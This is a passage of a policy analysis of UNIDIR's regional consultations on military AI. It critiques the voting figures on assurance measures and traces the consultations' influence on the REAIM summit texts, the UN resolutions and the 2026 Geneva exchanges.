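Participants cared most about how the swarm would behave in use. Consistent reliability received 18.8% to 23.9% of the vote in four regions, and performance reviews received 15.6% to 18.5% in all five. In Latin America and the Caribbean, reliability received only 12.5%, and legal reviews came first with 25%. This fits the region's emphasis on protecting civilians, though its legal traditions are just one possible explanation among others.

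### Where the text and the tables disagree

Some of Afina's general statements do not match the figures in the annex. The sums and averages below are calculated from UNIDIR's published percentages and are not UNIDIR's own.

For electronic warfare, Afina writes that access to pre-deployment information, control of maintenance and consistent reliability together received a substantial share of the votes in every region. Their combined share was 53.3% in Africa but only 23.3% in Europe and North America, below the 30% they would have received if votes had been spread evenly across all the measures. Pre-deployment information received no votes in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only reliability, performance reviews and disclosure of vulnerabilities received more than 10% in every region.

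Afina also states that measures for maintaining and sustaining a system received their strongest and most consistent support for electronic warfare. But control of maintenance averaged 9.5% across the regions for electronic warfare and 11.2% for the swarm. Even when the votes for reliability are added, the combined share is higher for the swarm in four of the five regions.

Afina also claims that no region gave a significant share to outside audits of the electronic warfare system, but Europe and North America gave them 13.3%, the same share as reliability. Elsewhere Afina describes participants from that region as open to such audits, which fits the figures better, although they gave audits only 3.1% for the swarm.

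The Europe and North America column in the table above adds up to 93.4%, while every other column in the annex comes within 0.2 points of 100%. The missing 6.6 points would match two votes out of 31. It is impossible to tell which measures those votes were for, or whether they were spoiled, so some of the region's figures may be too low.

A different problem affects the conclusion that states see assurance as a "portfolio" of measures rather than looking for one dominant safeguard. Participants had to choose three measures, so the result would have been a portfolio whatever they thought. The voters also included outside experts, and the published figures do not separate their votes from those of officials.

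### How many people voted?

Afina writes that the annex contains the aggregated votes for each region, but it gives only percentages. It is still possible to work out the smallest number of votes that would produce them. For example, only totals of 24 or more can produce all the Latin American and Caribbean percentages for electronic warfare. The smallest totals for that system are:

| Region | Smallest total that fits | Voters, at three votes each | Effect of one vote |
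|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 135 | 45 | 0.7 points |
| Asia-Pacific | 95 | At least 32 | 1.1 points |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 66 | 22 | 1.5 points |
| Europe and North America | 30 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 8 | 4.2 points |

The true totals could be larger, because 48 votes can produce the same percentages as 24. But the smallest possible totals are plausible for single meetings, and those for the other two systems are within a few votes of these. The two regions with the fewest apparent votes held their meetings partly online, which may have reduced participation. Asia-Pacific's total is not divisible by three, so some people there may not have used all their votes.

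On these totals, the contrast over outside audits of the decision-support system rests on five votes in Europe and North America and one in Asia-Pacific. Electronic warfare shows a similar contrast, with four votes and none respectively, but mostly the same people were probably voting. The two groups seem to have had different preferences, but these votes don't establish whether their governments do.

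Afina says that using percentages gives each participant's vote equal weight, but this is true only within a region. If the smallest totals are right, one Latin American or Caribbean vote changed its region's result almost six times as much as one African vote changed Africa's. Overall rankings can therefore depend on how the regions' results are combined. For electronic warfare, access to pre-deployment information ranks fifth if every region counts equally, but second if every vote does.

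Afina cautions that the results are "indicative of priorities expressed during the consultations" and do not represent regional positions. This caution is warranted, although Afina also describes the results as a snapshot of how each region would "typically" approach assurance. They fall well short of showing, for instance, that African states reject outside audits. Voters had only three choices and little time, so those who passed over audits did not necessarily oppose them.

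### After something goes wrong

In the second part of the exercise, participants reviewed an incident in which an AI system had first worked as intended but still caused unintended consequences, and then malfunctioned. The meeting for Europe and North America skipped this part for lack of time. Participants elsewhere wanted clear procedures for suspending the system, sending in forensic investigators and informing the public and neighbouring states. They worried that operators under time pressure would trust the software too much, and that buyers in poorer countries would have no legal remedy against a foreign supplier unless the contract settled liability. To prevent another incident, they proposed kill switches, zones around protected sites where the system could not operate, and better interfaces. These would show commanders, for example, whether civilians are present and how much collateral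 damage is predicted, and explain what counts as success wherever they display a "success rate".

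## How far did the reports reach the REAIM summits and the United Nations?

The consultations probably influenced the REAIM summits, but mostly through the governments that ran the meetings rather than through UNIDIR's reports. Korea, the Netherlands and Spain heard the regional views in person and hosted the summits. Korea and the Netherlands also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI lists the 2024 consultations and reproduces a submission from UNIDIR, but its summary of states' views does not cite UNIDIR's report on those consultations.

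### The Seoul Blueprint

Afina writes that Korea "crystallized" the views from the first round in the Blueprint for Action, which about 60 states endorsed at the Seoul summit in September 2024. Both the Blueprint and the 2024 report cover compliance with international law and ethics, cooperation with companies and civil society, and capacity-building. The Blueprint also refers to regional legal instruments, which fits the African states' emphasis on the African Charter. African participants later welcomed the attention to armed groups in the summit texts, a concern at all five meetings in 2024.

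This is weak evidence of influence, because almost anyone drafting a text on military AI in 2024 would have included international law and capacity-building. Afina does not trace any passage of the Blueprint to a particular meeting. Comparing drafts from before and after the meetings would be a better test.

The meetings themselves are more likely than the 2024 report to have influenced the summit's text. UNIDIR published the report in the same month as the summit, when Korea was probably finishing the text. Some states had also discussed a draft with Korea in online consultations before the summit, which gave them a more direct way to change the wording.

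Some states found their views missing from the Blueprint, although "crystallized" also suggests that it reflected every region. Participants from Europe and North America liked its approach to risk, while Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing harm. Some participants thought it neglected the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. Its wording on nuclear weapons was another obstacle to endorsement for some Latin American and Caribbean states.

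### "Pathways to Action"

The A Coruña summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has 28 paragraphs. In it, REAIM invites governments, companies and others to start putting the principles of the two earlier texts into practice. Afina's main conclusion from the second round was the same, and several of the participants' more specific requests also match the text:

| What participants wanted in 2025 | What *Pathways to Action* contains |
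|---|---|
| More specific language on decision-support systems | Such systems should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Guidance on investigating incidents | Audit trails, incident reporting and digital forensics |
| Better user interfaces | An invitation to industry to address interface design early |
| Attention to artificial general intelligence | A warning that fast advances, including superintelligence, may outpace methods of assurance |
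| A network of centres of excellence | Regional centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs |
| Recognition of the gap in AI capabilities | Capacity-building for developing countries and a reference to "existing asymmetries" |
| Guidance on responsible procurement | Testing requirements in procurement, but no wider framework |
| One international contact point for REAIM | National contact points only |
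| A long-term strategy for REAIM | A description of its added value, without short- or long-term goals |

*Pathways to Action* does not mention nuclear weapons, which removes one of the Latin American and Caribbean objections to the Blueprint. The consultations may have led to this omission, since the conveners had heard the objection directly. But leaving out a divisive subject is also a common way to attract signatures, and some participants from other regions had wanted REAIM to do more on nuclear weapons.

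The overlap is more detailed than in 2024, so influence is more plausible, but the text does not mention UNIDIR or the consultations. It cites the UN Secretary-General's report, both General Assembly resolutions and the work of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands set up. The text's most distinctive phrase, "responsible by design", comes from the title of the commission's report.

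Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, was one of that commission's experts, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) in its account of an October 2025 UN event. UNIDIR's ideas could therefore have reached A Coruña through the commission, UNIDIR's advice to Spain or the consultations. The published 2026 report is the least likely route because UNIDIR launched it at the summit.

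Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that only 35 of 80 states signed the text. More than 50 had endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, so support did not widen after a second round of consultations. The consultations may still have persuaded some governments to sign, and others may have declined for unrelated reasons.

### The first UN resolution and the call for views

The UN's work on military AI began in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. The committee adopted a draft resolution on the subject on 6 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Netherlands and Korea had proposed it less than five months after the last meeting of the first round of consultations. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record.

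In the 2024 UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and encouraged one another to hold exchanges on its "responsible application" with academics, civil society, regional organisations and companies. The REAIM consultations fit that description well, but the resolution names neither REAIM nor UNIDIR. The clearest link between the resolution and REAIM is their common sponsors. UNIDIR later told the UN that the resolution built on political momentum from REAIM and from the US-led political declaration on military AI, which seems likely given who sponsored the resolution.

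The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs wrote to governments on 12 February 2025, and the Secretary-General's report includes the replies that arrived by 11 April. UNIDIR had briefed states in December 2024 and wrote a briefing note in 2025 to support them in this process. It is hard to tell which states used this help in writing their replies.

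### What the Secretary-General's report took from the consultations

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (5 June 2025) contains replies from 31 states and the European Union. Egypt was the only African government to reply, although at least twelve African countries had sent representatives to Nairobi the year before. Five Latin American governments replied, compared with the fourteen on Korea's list for Santiago. The consultations therefore gathered views from many governments that did not reply to the UN. UNIDIR's reports include views that the UN document lacks, especially from these two regions, though they rarely name the states concerned.

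The Secretary-General's summary lists the REAIM summits among state-led initiatives and the 2024 consultations among regional ones. It also records that states had taken part in activities UNIDIR organised. These references show that governments considered the meetings worth reporting, but not that anyone used Afina's analysis of regional agreements and differences.

In their replies, Chile described the Santiago meeting, and Korea called the summits and consultations an "incubator" for expertise and mutual understanding. Russia objected to the whole process, calling the summits divisive and non-inclusive and saying that their outcome documents could not be a basis for further work. It also rejected the concept of "responsible" use as a Western one without consensus support. Any finding from the consultations would therefore face opposition at the UN, whatever its content.

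In its 11 April reply to the UN, UNIDIR put forward ideas similar to those in its 2024 report. It said that states' different definitions of the "military domain" give negotiators useful context and need not be barriers, much as Afina had argued about regional differences in general. But the reply does not mention the regional consultations or the 2024 report.

The reply also contains a road map of ten actions, one multilateral, two regional and seven national:

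- **Multilateral:** States would set up a UN process on military AI. They could use it to agree on core principles, develop these into voluntary norms and organise training.
- **Regional:** Regional organisations would develop guidelines and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as exchanging information to reduce mistrust. Different regions would also compare their approaches.
- **National:** Each government would write a strategy, set up review bodies, and adopt rules on transparency and data. It would manage systems over their whole life cycle, train personnel and update military guidelines.

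UNIDIR separately published a ten-step road map in July 2025. By then the Secretary-General had recommended that states take concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The recommendation resembles UNIDIR's multilateral proposal, but it cannot be credited to UNIDIR because several governments had also proposed a dedicated process.

### The second resolution and the Geneva exchanges

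The Netherlands and Korea returned to the First Committee with a follow-up resolution. Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee* reports that the committee adopted it on 6 November 2025. The full Assembly approved it by 167 votes to 5, according to a United Nations press release, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs dates the approval to 1 December 2025.

Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against this resolution. The US had supported the first one, but this time its delegation said the text could begin to create global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

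The resolution provided for much less than the process the Secretary-General and UNIDIR had recommended. States agreed to a single three-day meeting of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states and to companies, academics, civil society and regional organisations. The starting point was the Secretary-General's report, so the regional consultations could enter the discussion through it even if nobody raised them separately.

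The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gave Dutch and Korean representatives speaking slots in both the opening session and the session on next steps. Participants were to discuss what "military domain" and "responsibility" mean, both of which had divided states in the regional consultations, as well as procurement, capacity-building and initiatives outside the UN. The agenda mentions neither REAIM nor UNIDIR, and the topics could have come from other sources. Russia, for instance, had asked for common terminology in its 2025 reply.

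*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information exchanges. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, but most agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly could do next.

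That question was due to go to the First Committee in autumn 2026, along with the Office for Disarmament Affairs' factual summary of the exchanges. Just Security wrote in July that the exchanges could lead to a single, more universal forum on military AI, but that the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of great powers would probably make this difficult.

### Why states did not endorse the summit texts

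The 2026 report is more useful as a record of states' views of REAIM than as evidence of its influence. Afina found that states that refused to endorse a text had often not rejected the initiative. Many that declined to endorse the Blueprint kept attending the consultations.

Some of their reasons were administrative. Governments without a national policy on military AI were reluctant to sign an international text first, while those with one could more easily check whether the text fitted it. A few states said they first saw the Blueprint at the summit, too late to get approval, which can involve several ministries. Organisers had sometimes invited ministries of the same government separately, which caused friction between them. Officials also changed jobs between summits and had no system for passing on what they had learned to their successors.

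REAIM's organisers could fix many of these problems fairly easily. Sharing the draft earlier and naming a single contact point would help, although states acknowledged that a host could struggle to reconcile too many comments. Visa problems and the reliance on English also have practical solutions.

Other objections concerned who controls the initiative. A number of participants saw it as Western-led, and some of them worried about double standards. A few wanted to know how the hosts choose whom to invite, and participants also noted that certain states were absent. They also worried that states would apply a non-binding text unevenly, particularly since it set the same expectations for countries with and without advanced AI. Sharing drafts earlier would do little about these concerns.

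Participants also disagreed about how detailed a summit text should be. Some wanted more detail, such as which forms of human involvement are acceptable in a particular use of AI, to help them write national policy. Others wanted the A Coruña text to remain fairly general. Adding detail may therefore make the text more useful to some governments but harder for others to sign.

### The UN or an informal forum?

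Many states told UNIDIR that they preferred the UN for discussions between governments. The UN is open to every state and has known rules of procedure, while REAIM's rules are less clear and its hosts decide whom to invite. Small foreign ministries cannot send experts to every meeting, so some planned to prioritize the First Committee. Others worried that discussions outside the UN would gradually shape their international commitments anyway.

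Supporters of REAIM valued it as an informal place to raise awareness, exchange experience and learn from companies about current technology. They liked that both foreign and defence ministries took part, although many participants thought the defence sector had still been left out. A few states considered some topics too sensitive for diplomats and wanted armed forces to discuss them directly.

The UN process has wider support than the summits, with 167 votes for the second resolution compared with 35 signatures on *Pathways to Action*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because voting for the resolution largely meant supporting more talks, while *Pathways to Action* recommends how armed forces should test, review and use AI. Some governments could easily support more talks but hesitate to endorse those recommendations.

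The UN and REAIM also each partly offset the other's weakness. The UN includes Russia, but Russia opposes binding measures there, and the United States stayed away from the Geneva exchanges. REAIM can proceed without such states, but its texts do not commit them. REAIM's clearest advantage was its access to companies and researchers, but the Geneva exchanges were also open to them, so this advantage will shrink if the UN continues in that format.

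### REAIM as an "implementation accelerator"

Several participants proposed that the First Committee provide room for discussions between states, while REAIM would become an "implementation accelerator" and a bridge to companies, researchers and civil society. *Pathways to Action* partly adopts this proposal, describing REAIM as a platform for generating and testing practical ideas that complement other initiatives.

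States gave UNIDIR a long list of recommendations for such work, within REAIM and beyond:

- programmes that train local instructors, who then train others
- a repository of good practices and a compendium of confidence-building measures
- baseline expectations for suppliers, based on international law
- a network of technology companies, defence contractors and smaller firms
- real cases of AI use in war and peacetime, which states and companies would submit voluntarily
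- regular tabletop exercises

Most of this could go ahead without a treaty or a new UN process. A government that buys a decision-support system next year needs to know what test data to request, even if diplomats are still discussing definitions.

The division is imperfect because practical guidance often settles questions of principle. For example, participants asked whether pressing a button counts as meaningful human involvement. If REAIM answers this in guidance for buyers, it will decide a question that many states wanted to keep at the UN. Guidance on how much a supplier must disclose raises a similar problem, since states disagree about how to balance transparency and national security. REAIM could avoid some of this by publishing several worked examples instead of one standard, but poorer buyers would then get less of the clear guidance they asked for.

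Some of the recommendations would also increase the role of UNIDIR or similar bodies. States suggested a neutral UN coordinator for regional training, a UN-led index of national readiness and formal recognition of UNIDIR's guidelines for national strategies on AI in security and defence, which it issued in draft in 2024. *Pathways to Action* adopted none of these proposals. UNIDIR's experience with the consultations makes it an obvious candidate for some of this work, but it also facilitated the meetings and wrote the summary, so the proposals may not reflect independent demand for its services.
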